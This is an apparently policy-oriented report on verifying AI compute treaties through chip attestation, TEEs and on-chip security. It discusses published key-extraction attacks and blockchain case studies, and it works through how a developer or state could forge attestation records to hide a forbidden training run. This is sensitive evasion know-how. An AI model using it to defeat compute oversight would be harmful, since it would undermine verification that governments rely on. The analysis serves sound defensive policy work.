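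| Part of the record | With a trustworthy key | With a key the owner has extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the program | The machine loaded this program | The owner says that it did |
| Commitment to the data | The data are fixed, and the program read them | The data are fixed |
| Hashes of the checkpoints | Each checkpoint came from the one before | The numbers behind the hashes are fixed, but may have come from anywhere |
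| Time | The chip signed after the inspectorate asked | The inspectorate knows when it received the record |

The guarantees that survive key extraction are those that do not depend on the chip. A hash still commits the developer to the hashed data, and the inspectorate's own clock still shows when the record arrived, so the developer cannot rewrite last month's record today. But it can still submit a false record on time. The signature then proves only that someone with the key approved the statement, as a signed letter from the developer would. The same is true of DDRop and Mior, where the key is safe but the chip signs a hash that the owner supplied.

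Suppose a developer has 1,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. In thirty days they can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the proposed treaty's threshold of 10^24, so they would exceed it even at half speed. The developer spends the month training a forbidden model. The inspectorate knows that the GPUs exist and expects the register to show how 720,000 GPU-hours were used, so the developer fills those hours with a record of a permitted run that never happened.

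If the GPUs sit in 125 servers of eight, and each server signs a report every hour, the fictitious month-long run needs 90,000 signatures. An ordinary computer can make them in about a minute. The checkpoints can be random numbers if the inspectorate sees only their hashes. The forged record then covers the whole month, with no missing links or unexplained hours.

A record with random numbers in place of checkpoints would fail re-execution, in which the inspectorate opens two neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the hour of training between them. Training from the first would not produce the second. A careful forger would therefore do some real training. For example, it could train a small permitted model with 10^23 operations, save genuine checkpoints, and lie only about how many GPUs were busy and for how long. Every sample would then pass re-execution. But that job takes about 28,000 GPU-hours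 at full speed, so the developer's false figures would imply that its GPUs ran at less than 4 per cent of their peak.

The rule of thumb described earlier for converting operations into GPU-hours could catch this. An inspectorate that assumes 50 per cent utilisation would credit the job with about 56,000 GPU-hours and ask about the other 664,000. The developer could answer that its software is badly written, and the inspectorate would have to investigate, since real utilisation varies widely. The arithmetic and the repeated computation would have prompted the question, with no help from the signatures.

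Extracted keys also weaken reports as evidence against a developer. If a report showed a forbidden program on one of its servers, the developer could reply that a thief or a rival had taken the key and forged the report. That would have sounded far-fetched before TEE.fail. A domestic regulator can partly solve this by making the developer's own declaration legally binding, so that a false declaration is an offence regardless of who signed the reports, but between states there may be no court to hear the case.

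### One key per machine, and lists of known machines

SGX, Intel's older TEE, protects single programs. Each SGX platform has its own key, so one leak compromises only that processor's identity, as Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains with reference to the DDR4 attacks. However, a relying party cannot tell whether a stolen key produced a given report. If it accepts reports from any genuine chip, an attacker with one leaked key can impersonate any number of machines. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

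Chuang and colleagues recommend that relying parties stop accepting every genuine chip and check that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre or, more strictly, accept only listed processors known to be in safe places. They report that several blockchain projects have begun to do both. Intel's advice is similar, since a platform's owner can show which machines it controls by identifying the certificates they use. A tenant otherwise has only a weak need for a guarantee that evidence comes from an identified machine, but that guarantee now protects it against a key stolen elsewhere.

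Registration also helps an inspectorate a good deal. With a list of the developer's processors, it would notice 125 servers all signing with the same key. The developer in the example would therefore need 125 keys and, for DDRop, a board in each server, at a cost of about $20,000 in parts. This would stop a clever individual but would hardly stop a company with 1,000 GPUs and a month of forbidden training to hide, and I see no obvious reason why a state laboratory that had carried out the attack once could not do it 125 times.

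The list also gives an inspectorate less assurance than it gives a tenant, because the inspectorate's listed machines are in the developer's building, while the tenant's are in a building guarded by someone trustworthy. The list prevents the developer from inventing machines or borrowing a stranger's, but it cannot show that a listed machine's key has not been extracted.

### Revocation and the reports already on file

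When a chip maker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key's certificate, and relying parties that check its revocation list will reject the key from then on. This is a reasonable fix for a tenant, who is deciding whether to release a secret and wants to know whether the key is good now.

Revocation depends on someone noticing the leak. A researcher who extracts a key discloses it, and a thief who sells forged reports may eventually be discovered. A developer that extracts keys from its own servers has no reason to tell anyone, and the reports it forges with them look the same as real ones.

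Even if the leak is discovered, revoking the key does not establish when it happened. An inspectorate that learns in December that a server's key has leaked may have reports from that server going back to January. Some may be genuine, but the inspectorate cannot tell which from the signatures, so the cautious course is to discard them all. Discarding the reports from even a few servers could leave a significant gap in the evidence. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, four servers hold 32 of them, enough to reach 10^24 operations in about a year.

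If the inspectorate has independent evidence that nobody could have tampered with the server before a certain date, such as a seal that was intact at the last visit, it can still rely on the reports it received before then. This does not extend to reports that the developer only says it signed before then, because anyone with the key can write any date.

A flaw in a whole product line is worse for an archive of reports than one leaked key. Mior affects a type of processor, and installing the fix for Fabricked did not close it. An inspectorate that had insisted on that fix and then collected reports from AMD servers through the summer of 2026 would have learned in November that the owner could have forged any of them. As with the gaps in Meta's service, an update would not make the old reports trustworthy. The inspectorate would have to rely on evidence that did not come from the processor,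 such as power readings or saved checkpoints, which it would have only if it had decided to collect them before anyone knew of the flaw.

### Recognising a chip without a key

Another possibility is to identify a chip by its physical properties. Small manufacturing variations make a part of one GPU slightly faster than the same part of another, or make it draw slightly more current for the same task. An inspectorate could measure these differences on each new GPU before the developer takes delivery, and compare them with later measurements.

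A fingerprint would involve no secret to steal, because a developer could know its GPU's fingerprint perfectly and still be unable to make another GPU that has it. The developer might be able to imitate the measurements in software, so the inspectorate would need unpredictable tests and its own clock or probe near the chip, much as with the timed memory challenges. Measuring the fingerprint in place would expose a developer that presented a GPU report from another computer.

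The measurements would have to be very precise. Among 10,000 GPUs there are about 50 million pairs, so a method that confused two chips once in a million comparisons would leave about 50 pairs it could not tell apart. It would also have to recognise the same GPU after a year of wear, at a different temperature and with a new driver. If it failed once in a thousand tries, each check of all 10,000 GPUs would produce about ten false alarms.

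Fingerprinting is in some tension with the power monitoring described earlier, because it relies on differences between GPUs of the same type, while making reference recordings on the inspectorate's own chips assumes that such GPUs behave alike. Both could work if the differences between individual chips are much smaller than those between jobs but still large enough to measure reliably. Confirming this would require tests on large numbers of data-centre GPUs, with someone trying to defeat the method.

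A fingerprint can show that a particular GPU is in its rack and responding, but the inspectorate would still need other evidence of what the GPU ran.

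## Blockchain networks whose members own their enclaves

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so no single operator can rewrite it. Some blockchains run smart contracts, programs that hold and move money by fixed rules. Because every computer runs each contract to check the others' results, every operator can normally see everyone's balances and trades. Several networks run their contracts inside TEEs to keep this data private. In the most open design, anyone could join with a home computer by presenting a valid attestation report.

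The networks had little information about who owned these machines, and an owner could profit by reading or altering the data. Relying parties therefore had to trust reports from owners with a reason to cheat, and parties to an AI treaty would have to do the same.

### Secret Network's master key

Secret Network, launched in 2020, runs its contracts in enclaves, which are programs protected by Intel's SGX. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, by academic researchers, describes the design. A user's device encrypts each transaction with the network's public key. Every validator, a computer that processes transactions, keeps the matching private key in its enclave. The enclaves decrypt the transaction, run the contract and write the encrypted result to the ledger, so the validators' owners see only ciphertext.

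All the validators have to reach the same result, so they need the same keys, which come from one secret called the consensus seed. Any machine that registered with an acceptable attestation report received the seed. *SGX.Fail* reports that registering cost one unit of the network's currency, then worth less than a dollar. Because the ledger is public and permanent, anyone who extracted the seed from one machine could read all of the network's private transactions, back to the start of the chain.

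In August 2022, researchers published a flaw in some Intel processors that exposed enclave secrets. Intel planned to keep accepting unpatched machines until March 2023 to give owners time to update. The SGX.Fail researchers bought a PC with the flaw, registered it like any other member and extracted the real network's seed. They proved this by signing a message with a key derived from the seed, then destroyed the key material.

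SCRT Labs, which develops the network, stopped all registration on 4 October, a day after learning of the problem. It later removed the vulnerable machines, limited new members to server hardware and began work on replacing the seed, so that a stolen copy would decrypt only old data. No money was at risk, because the network used enclaves only for secrecy and validators still checked each other's results, so one compromised enclave could not alter a balance.

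Secret Network and the researchers disagreed about whether anyone else had already extracted the seed. Secret Network (2022) counted about 20 vulnerable machines that had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. It traced nearly all the others to known participants and was confident that no data had leaked. SGX.Fail replied that nobody could know for certain, because an owner who had registered in time could extract the seed privately months later, and a careful attacker could have avoided registering the vulnerable machine on the ledger at all. The researchers had the stronger argument, because extracting the seed, unlike registering a machine, leaves no record.

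Researchers obtained the seed again in 2025, at first only on the test network. WireTap, which attacks DDR4 servers, used a forged report to join that network and receive its seed. In October, Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key without forging a report, by extracting a validator's own key from its enclave. Better protection for Intel's signing keys would therefore not have prevented the second attack.

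By the time WireTap became public, Secret Network had closed admission, restricted membership to listed machines and changed the seed. Its admission rules have changed repeatedly since 2022.

| Period | Who could add a machine |
|---|---|
| Until October 2022 | Anyone with a report that Intel accepted |
| October 2022 | Nobody |
| From November 2022 | Anyone with a processor not known to be vulnerable, later only with server hardware |
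| September 2025 | Nobody |
| Version 1.23, planned for November 2025 | Anyone the members approved by vote, or anyone renting from Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| May 2026 | Only owners of listed machines, including those on Azure |

Secret Network's *Adding Nodes via Governance Proposal*, the source for the last row, asks applicants for the name people already know them by. Voting members cannot see whether an applicant has attached equipment to the server, so they judge the applicant's reputation.

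Someone also has to maintain the list and the software that enforces it. SCRT Labs announced in *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* that it would end official support on 1 September 2026 and that the network's continued operation would depend on other validators. Some members prepared an upgrade to keep the network running without the company and scheduled a vote for August.

### False claims of work, and undetected trading

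WireTap also attacks Crust, a network whose members prove that they are storing data. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with an extracted key and a modified enclave could fake those proofs. Of all these cases, this is the closest to a developer under inspection, because the owner wants others to believe it has done work that it has not, and has no interest in reading anyone's secrets.

BuilderNet, which the research company Flashbots helps develop, handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Companies called block builders choose which pending transactions go into the next block and in what order. A builder who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price, a practice called frontrunning. BuilderNet runs the builder's software in Intel confidential virtual machines so that the operator cannot see the pending transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed on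 a laboratory copy that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and frontrun without being detected.

Flashbots answered that the real system was unaffected. It admits only approved operators, who must run their machines in approved clouds and connect from listed network addresses. That is a good defence of BuilderNet, but it relies on the clouds' physical security, since the attestation report alone would not have stopped an operator who kept the server at home.

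The borrowed GPU report described earlier was used in a test of dstack, Phala Network's tools for running ordinary software in confidential virtual machines. Two unprotected applications passed NVIDIA's check: a tool for hosting programming notebooks and an interface to a language model. Four weeks earlier, Phala (2025) had responded to WireTap by replacing SGX with Intel's newer TDX, which it described as hardened against physical attacks on the memory connection. TEE.fail then broke TDX with a physical attack on that connection.

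### Splitting the key

dstack's key service is designed to allow for TEEs that fail. In *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025), a group of machines holds the root key for all applications, and a smart contract publishes the hashes of the software those machines may run. In the simpler version, every machine has a copy of the key, so the key survives as long as one machine does, but any one of them can leak it.

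The other version splits the key by Shamir's secret sharing. If any two machines together should be able to recover the key, the key is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each machine holds a different point on that line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone is compatible with every possible key, so a thief who breaks into one machine learns nothing about the key. If recovery should require more than two machines, the scheme uses a curve instead of a line.

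If a network has 20 machines and each owner has a 5 per cent chance of extracting what their machine holds, a key copied to every machine has a 64 per cent chance of leaking. If the key is instead split so that recovering it takes seven shares, the probability falls to about 1 in 30,000. These figures assume that the extractions are independent, but a flaw in one processor type would break many machines at once. One person could also own seven of the machines, which is easy when joining costs a dollar.

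Splitting the key protects a secret but doesn't show that a computation was done correctly. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, points out that adding operators makes false results easier to catch but secrets harder to protect. If 20 operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but if all 20 hold the same secret, one dishonest operator is enough to reveal it.

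### Proof that a machine is in a data centre

According to the essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks already screened its operators or began to. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation report.

A less restrictive approach is to accept strangers as long as their machines are in a well-guarded building, but an ordinary attestation report cannot show where a machine is. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to the essay, someone could run it in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

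There are several ways to add the location:

- Microsoft signs a statement that a confidential virtual machine is running in Azure.
- Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, under which any hosting company can sign the identity numbers of the machines it controls. The number also appears in the attestation report, so a relying party can match the two. The tools were not ready when the essay appeared.
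- In the Proof of Cloud alliance, which Secret Network formed with Phala and others, members check that each other's servers are in cloud data centres. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes an early ceremony that used random challenges and checked the reports as they came in. It covered five machines.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works even if the server's administrator is hostile. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that also measures software at start-up. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key. The processor's report includes a hash of another key, and the TPM releases that key only if the server started the expected software. If an administrator combined a report from a machine at home with TPM evidence from a real data centre, the mismatch would expose them. The team built a prototype on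 Google's servers with Intel TDX.

This method rules out a dishonest tenant or administrator but not a dishonest provider. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", reasoning that the damage to its reputation from attacking its own machines would outweigh any gain. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) adds that these proofs show only that a machine was in the provider's inventory at one moment. A colluding data centre could move an endorsed machine elsewhere, and the machine would keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expired or the provider corrected its records.

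Each of these schemes relies on a custodian, a party other than the machine's user who keeps people away from the hardware and tells the truth about where it is. That may be reasonable for a blockchain, but it means giving up the original claim that the chip's signature makes the owner's honesty irrelevant. The relying party must again trust a cloud company with a reputation to lose, as the hospital does.

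### Devices that guard themselves

A machine could operate without a custodian if opening it destroyed its secrets. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which Flashbots launched, is working on such chips. In one project, the chip would regenerate its signing key when needed, rather than store it, using tiny variations in its silicon that probing tends to destroy. Other projects aim to publish the chip's design and inspect finished chips without damaging them, so that users would not have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

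These are research programmes. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the signing device would take four years, and a complete new TEE still needs a feasibility study. Flashbots also mentions spaceTEE, which isolates a computer by verifying that it is running in a satellite. This would keep the owner away from the hardware after launch, but someone would still have to vouch for what was launched.

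### Deposits and penalties

Blockchain networks often require members to lock up a deposit, which they lose if the network proves that they cheated. Some projects that rely on attestation have added this penalty, called slashing. It could deter a covert adversary, but only if cheating leaves evidence.

The deposit, like a regulator's fine, must be larger when the network is less likely to catch a cheat. BuilderNet's laboratory test and the dispute over Secret Network's seed suggest that a member can read a secret on its own machine with almost no chance of being caught, so no practical deposit would deter this.

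Penalties suit Crust's problem better, because a customer can ask for a stored file and notice that it is missing. They would also suit false declarations by an AI developer if an inspectorate repeated part of the declared computation. Deposits have another weakness in an open network, where a member who loses one can rejoin under another name.

### Visiting the members

An inspectorate would deal with a handful of companies whose names and addresses it knows, so a developer caught cheating could not rejoin under a new identity. Its inspectors could also check machines one at a time, as the Proof of Cloud members do. Checking each machine is a serious obstacle for a network of strangers, but a site with 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 eight-GPU servers, which a permanent team could inspect. The team would then need seals or repeat visits to know that nobody had opened the servers afterwards.

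Finding a disinterested custodian is harder. If a developer rents its GPUs, the cloud provider might serve as custodian, and a domestic regulator could make the provider legally responsible for the machines. But the provider may depend on the developer's business or own a stake in the developer, and some developers run their own data centres. Under a treaty, the provider would usually answer to the government whose compliance is in question. The Ritual engineer's essay warns that a government can secretly compel a cloud company within its reach to cooperate, even one with a reputation for honesty.

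Secret Network's experience also suggests that an inspectorate should not put the same test questions or decryption key in every protected machine at a site, because the developer would then need to break only one machine to get them. Separate keys and questions for each machine would limit the loss, and the inspectorate should be able to replace them without waiting for proof of a leak.

Cross-checking carries over less easily to training. Validators catch each other's false results because they all run the same contracts, but nobody else runs a developer's training job, so the inspectorate would have to pay to rerun at least a sample of it.

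A blockchain network can also reject a machine it doubts and withhold its secrets, as a cloud tenant can. An inspectorate has nothing comparable to withhold, and it most needs to watch the servers that fail its checks.

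## Commercial chip security against a government that owns the machines

Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI development might first try to verify compliance using the security features already in their AI chips. Baker and colleagues call this the on-chip layer, one of six largely independent ways of checking compliance in their plan. Two of the others use devices attached to the outside of the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff and intelligence agencies. They want each layer to be able to verify an agreement by itself, so that verification can continue if one fails.

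The on-chip layer offers the closest view of what a chip did, because software on the chip can examine the code and data directly, whereas the inspectorate has to infer the work from a power meter's readings. But using this layer means relying on hardware that the inspectorate's rival owns and that a company in the rival's country may have designed.

### What the chips would have to do

Baker and colleagues consider only secure boot indispensable. It stops a chip from running unapproved system software. It must at least be tamper-evident, so that nobody can disable it without leaving signs, and it must come with a private key that the owner cannot read or replace unnoticed. Confidential computing would help, but the layer could work without it. Unless the chips also resist tampering, inspectors would have to examine a random sample of them.

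Approved system software could then issue the signed job certificates described earlier. But training uses many chips, and an owner could build a cluster that mixes approved chips with unapproved ones, which could pass data or issue instructions without any record. Baker and colleagues suggest that each approved chip check its neighbours' certificates before working with them, or that the cluster's main processor list the identity of every chip on each certificate. The chips would also need encrypted connections or repeated challenges to show that nobody had swapped a neighbour after the first check.

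To counter secret data centres, chips could be made to stop working without regular permission. This would go further, but it would restrain only chips made with the lock. The inspectorate would still have to find every factory that makes AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters too. Baker and colleagues expect it to do so mainly by off-chip means, such as intelligence and satellite images.

### What a government adds to an ordinary attacker

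Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the most difficult opponent, a government that owns the machines, acts together with all its domestic companies, and has some of the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world. Cankaya places such states in OC5, the top category of RAND's scale of attackers, published with its 2024 work on protecting model weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

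A government that owns the data centre has years to attack its chips, whereas a dishonest technician may get only a few minutes alone with a server. Some of those years may come before the agreement. If a chip spent 2025 and 2026 in the owner's building and the inspectors first arrive in 2027, they cannot know whether the owner has already copied its key. Inspecting the chip may not help, since someone who reads a key through equipment attached to the server can remove the equipment afterwards.

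Cankaya points out that the state can also build a copy of the inspected system, practise attacks on it in secret and use only those that have proved reliable. Suppose a developer has to tamper with 125 servers, as in the earlier example of a fictitious training run, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a trace that an inspector would notice. The chance of leaving no such trace on any server is about 28 per cent, which would deter most cheats. If practice reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent per server, that chance rises to about 88 per cent.

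Cankaya nevertheless thinks that secrecy puts the cheating state at a disadvantage. A state that wants to keep the benefits of the agreement has to stay hidden every time it attacks, whereas an open enemy can attack as often as it likes. The cheating state also has to defeat all the layers at once and forge plausible evidence from each, because missing evidence would itself raise suspicion. Rehearsal therefore helps much less against a scheme that combines several kinds of evidence than against one that depends on a single type of chip.

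A government also has the advantage of laboratories. The semiconductor industry regularly opens chips to diagnose failures or gather evidence for intellectual property lawsuits. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers remove the layers one by one, scan each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuits from the images. This destroys the chip, so a thief with only one may end up with nothing. A government can destroy dozens to learn how one chip model works, then apply that knowledge to the chips in its data centres.

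Finally, a government can pressure suppliers. Gloria Z thinks collusion by a chip maker, or a secret backdoor, is not far-fetched when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake. Cankaya doubts the parties would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

### Why today's chips would probably fail

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed the record of hardware security, which they call mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that carried a high security certification. Apple, Android, SpaceX and NVIDIA have all had secure boot failures. Intel reported that researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in confidential computing and related security hardware made by Intel and AMD. One expert said the security community had broken every hardware security module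 (a part dedicated to protecting keys) that it had got hold of.

The iPhone, however, is evidence that a company can make attacks much harder if it controls both hardware and software and keeps working on the problem. In the early and middle 2010s people often got around the iPhone's secure boot, a practice known as jailbreaking. Today the publicly known methods work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. But a phone maker mostly defends against its customers and thieves, and governments may have methods that are not publicly known.

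AI chips also lack some precautions the experts recommended. NVIDIA's GPUs handle security on a processor that also does other work, instead of on a separate module simple enough to examine thoroughly. Hardware companies seldom invite leading laboratories to attack their products. When Baker and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme, and companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, which is far less than a state would pay to hide a training run.

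Some of these weaknesses come from the chips' commercial purpose. Checks slow the chips down, careful testing delays a release, and customers mostly pay for performance. Makers can fix flaws in firmware later, but they usually can't fix flaws in the silicon. Baker and colleagues note that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and that replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An inspectorate that discovered a flaw in the silicon would therefore have to either require the owner to replace the chips at great expense or accept weaker evidence for several years.

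Baker and colleagues conclude that, without a major effort, the on-chip layer will probably contain irreparable flaws that let a state get around it. They say existing features may be good enough, but physical attacks published since then make that harder to believe.

### Certificates for machines that do not exist

Even if nobody could open the chip, the inspectorate would still have to trust the manufacturer, which could certify a key that was never inside a chip.

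A developer with 10,000 registered GPUs could move 1,000 of them to a secret building. If the chip maker certified replacement keys under the same identities, an ordinary computer could sign attestations in place of the missing GPUs, and the inspectorate's register would look complete. Inspectors would discover this by visiting and counting the GPUs, but their evidence would then be the count rather than the signatures.

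The maker's power also threatens an honest owner. The holder of a false key could sign a report in which a forbidden program appears to run on a rival's machine. How much each side has to fear depends on where the chips come from:

| Data centre and chips | What the rival's inspectorate has to fear | What the owner has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, American chips | The maker certifies false keys to help its own government | Little from the maker |
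| Chinese developer, American chips | Mainly that the owner has broken the chips | Hidden access for a foreign power, or a forged report of a violation |
| Chinese developer, Chinese chips | The maker certifies false keys to help its own government | Little from the maker |

A single brand of chip therefore cannot reassure both sides. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers headquartered in one country is probably unacceptable, and suggests spreading trust by involving more keys. Each chip would need to sign with keys from both sides, so that neither side could forge a report alone. An owner who extracted both keys from a chip could still forge its reports.

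Revoking the maker's key to take control of the firmware, as described earlier, would not be enough, because the inspectorate also could not rely on the designer's list of expected hashes. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly simulate a correct start-up in a protected environment, record the hashes and use those for comparison. The owner's code would stay private.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford and other institutions, discusses having chips send signed replies to the inspectorate's challenges, perhaps every few seconds, which would leave the owner little time to modify a chip unnoticed. These replies are evidence only if the owner has not copied the chip's signing key. The report suggests that both sides monitor the supply chain and that inspectors be present when the chips are installed. Following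 new chips from the factory in this way could give both sides reason to believe that nobody had tampered with them before installation.

### Checking where a chip is

A signed reply can also indicate a chip's location. The inspectorate's server sends a fresh challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures the delay. The signal has to go out and back, and light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different countries could narrow the area further.

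This could show that declared chips had not left the country. It would also help governments that restrict chip exports, such as the United States. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness, because an owner that has extracted it can have another computer reply from the expected location while the chip is used elsewhere.

Location checks may also threaten the buyer of a foreign chip. Harack and colleagues warn that precise checks could endanger sensitive organisations such as armed forces. A deliberately imprecise check would reduce this risk. A state might also reduce it by taking public responsibility for a chip without saying where it is, and accepting inspections on demand. But a buyer who accepts a location feature still has to establish that it does nothing else, and neither the maker's assurances nor a signed report from the chip can prove that.

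Scher and Thiergart's low-technology alternative is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. Governments could start this immediately, and it would not depend on the chip's key. But the inspectors would need access to the data centres, which a government may find harder to grant than a signature from the chip.

### Looking for hidden changes

The two sides could open some chips to check that they contain only what their designer claims. Baker and colleagues split this into stages. The designer first discloses the design, perhaps only for the parts that matter to security. The inspectors then remove the layers of a randomly chosen chip, scan its layout, and compare it with the disclosed one. They must also confirm that the layout corresponds to the circuit described in the design files, and that the circuit has no backdoor.

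Comparing the scanned layout with the disclosed one could catch a factory or an owner that altered chips after the design was complete. If the designer put a backdoor in every chip, all the chips would match the disclosed layout, and only an examination of the design itself could reveal the backdoor. Inspectors would also have to check that a security module is connected to the rest of the chip as promised. Otherwise the designer could include a sound module as a decoy and have another circuit perform its functions.

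Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across. To save time, Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, scanning many samples at once, and searching only the parts that matter. Since nothing measures the lowest-level firmware, inspectors may need to read its memory directly from the silicon.

Harack and colleagues emphasise that these methods destroy the chips they examine. They know of no non-destructive way to map the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. A perfect result for one chip therefore gives only statistical assurance about the others. The strength of that assurance depends on how many altered chips the cheater needs. The figures below are for a site with 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, and assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when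 they open it.

| Altered chips at the site | Chips to open for a 95 per cent chance of finding one | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 300 | $9 million |
| 32 | About 900 | $27 million |
| 10 | About 2,600 | $78 million |
| 1 | 9,500 | $285 million |

Sampling could deter a hidden training run on 100 altered GPUs, or a slower one on 32, at a modest cost compared with the $300 million the site's GPUs are worth. Sampling fails when a single altered chip is enough, for example by giving an intruder access to the rest of a cluster. Harack and colleagues consider inspection after manufacture infeasible against that danger.

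The assumption that inspectors would recognise every altered chip they opened is also doubtful. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden fault by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon during manufacture. Because they added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the fault. Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, citing work which suggests that inspectors could find hidden analogue circuits by removing layers in selected areas. Both claims may be correct, since an added circuit leaves a physical structure to find. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered chips they opened, they would need to open about 600 chips to catch one of 100 altered ones.

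A designer could also lie about a chip's speed. If each GPU at the site performed 10 per cent more operations per second than its specification states, an inspectorate using the specification to calculate how long the declared jobs should take would overestimate the GPU-hours they needed. Running at full speed, the site could then perform 10^24 undeclared operations in less than twelve days. Baker and colleagues propose comparing new chips with known ones, which gives an approximate answer, or scanning the circuits and measuring the clock speed independently.

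Chip makers would resist much of this disclosure. Harack and colleagues expect strong opposition from leading companies and their governments, because joint checks of design and manufacture could reveal valuable trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it appears, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading designs. Companies may find that argument less persuasive than inspectors do, since they still hope to protect the secrets that haven't been stolen.

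Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could either build advanced chips together, if someone devised a procedure that protected the makers' secrets, or use older, simpler chips that inspectors can check after manufacture. As evidence that old chips are easier to inspect, the paper cites a 2024 study of individual gates in Intel's 1990s Pentium processor. A simple chip would be far too slow to train a large model, so it could serve only as a monitor alongside the AI chips.

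### Can two rivals trust the same chip?

Cankaya recommends that researchers put much less effort into processors that two rival states would both trust. Under the draft's rule, a state should distrust any digital chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI chips are among the most complicated objects anyone makes. Cankaya would instead have each side rely on its own processors and compare the results, so the two sides would not need a shared processor.

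Gloria Z accepts that today's protected environments are unacceptably vulnerable to an opponent of this kind, but is more optimistic about trusted hardware and sees its many flaws as work still to do rather than a fundamental limit. Complicated systems always have bugs, and secret designs slow the search for them. Years of deliberate attacks, followed by repairs, could build confidence. Gloria Z adds that AI systems skilled at finding flaws could speed up the repairs, although they would also help attackers.

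The essay proposes open hardware as the long-term answer. Linux and standard encryption methods became shared property because parties who distrusted one another depended on them and wanted to inspect them. Gloria Z expects the security parts of chips to follow. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square already produce open chip designs, and such designs are in some commercial products, including Chromebook laptops.

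Opening a chip's design protects against a backdoor that the designer hid in it. It does little about a factory that departs from the design, and Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing remains opaque. Letting an auditor into the factory would only transfer the trust to the auditor. An open design also does not stop the owner from attacking the finished chip in a laboratory. Gloria Z says there is no settled solution to the problem of trusting the companies that create and certify keys, so on the most difficult point the essay is closer to Cankaya than its general optimism suggests.

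Baker and colleagues fall between the two. They expect the layer to become possible only after specific research, and they list four tasks:

- a way for the approved system software to establish which model, data and code a job really uses, even if the owner disguises them;
- a method of comparing a scanned chip with its design files;
- open and thoroughly tested designs for secure boot, confidential computing and protection against tampering;
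- adoption of those designs in the leading AI chips.

Some of the software may be easier to secure than the rest. General-purpose Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. A hypervisor can have only tens of thousands of lines, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that such a program would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. An operating system that only had to run AI jobs could leave out much of what an ordinary one contains, and programmers might be able to prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

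The disagreement is partly about timing. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months on the chips they already have, and notes that new AI hardware takes years to develop. Baker and colleagues also suggest starting with methods that are closer to ready and adding a strong on-chip layer later. Gloria Z is writing about where an industry is heading. All three could be right if an agreement began with inspectors and external devices and gradually replaced them as better chips became available.

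Cankaya and Gloria Z differ on whether continued work could ever make a shared chip trustworthy enough. Cankaya's argument is strongest for an entire AI processor on which the agreement depends. It is weaker for a small security module that supplies one kind of evidence among several, since a false signature would then have to agree with power readings, machine counts and repeated computations. Even so, if valid signatures from a weak module persuaded the inspectorate to make fewer visits, a state that had broken the module would be better off than if there were no module.

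### Evidence that could settle the matter

A blind trial would test the claim that inspectors can find hidden changes. One laboratory would make a batch of security modules from an open design and alter some of them, including changes to the chemical treatment that leave the layout intact. A second would receive the design and the chips and try to identify the altered ones. The trial should use modules built with the same processes as current AI chips, because success with an old, simple chip would not answer Cankaya's objection.

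The batch would also need many unaltered chips, to measure how often inspectors wrongly report tampering. If they did so for one unaltered chip in a thousand, opening 300 at a single site would produce at least one false accusation about a quarter of the time. A false accusation may be tolerable if the two sides can examine the disputed chip together, but dangerous if one government treats it as proof of a violation.

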